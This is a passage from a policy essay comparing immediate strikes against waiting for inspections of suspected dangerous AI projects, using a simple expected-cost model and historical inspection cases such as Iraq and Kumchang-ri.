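The strongest argument against inspection, disclosure and reversible measures is that they give a guilty government time, which it can use to move chips, coach witnesses and finish the model while diplomats argue about access. Iraq hid weapons from inspectors in the 1990s, and Iran may have moved its uranium.

The cost of waiting depends on how close the project is to success. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a site is a dangerous project. As before, a strike costs 5, hitting an innocent site costs a further 20, and a successful project would cost 100. Striking now has an expected cost of 5 + 0.7 × 20, or 19. Suppose instead that the government waits for an inspection that reveals the truth, and can still strike afterward unless the project has succeeded in the meantime. If *h* is the chance that a real project succeeds during the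 wait, the expected cost is

0.3 × [100*h* + 5(1 − *h*)].

Waiting is better as long as *h* is below about 61 percent. If the feared loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the limit falls to about 6 percent. Both limits would be lower if inspectors could be fooled or the target could be moved.

For most suspected sites, *h* over a few weeks is probably small, since a large training run takes months and finishing a half-built hall takes longer. Inspections also hinder a cheat, who has to stop or hide work while inspectors are present. Blix argued to the Security Council that an effective inspection presence deters new weapons programs. A government can reduce *h* further by asking the owner to pause the disputed run until the visit is over. An innocent company would lose some computing time, which the accuser could offer to pay for. A refusal would be only modest evidence of guilt, because an innocent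 company might also refuse in order to protect its secrets or its lead over competitors.

The objection is much harder to answer if AI systems can improve themselves within days or weeks, as some researchers expect. Negotiating access to Kumchang-ri took months, and a visit arranged from scratch would come too late. The visit rules, inspectors and equipment would have to be in place before the suspicion arose.
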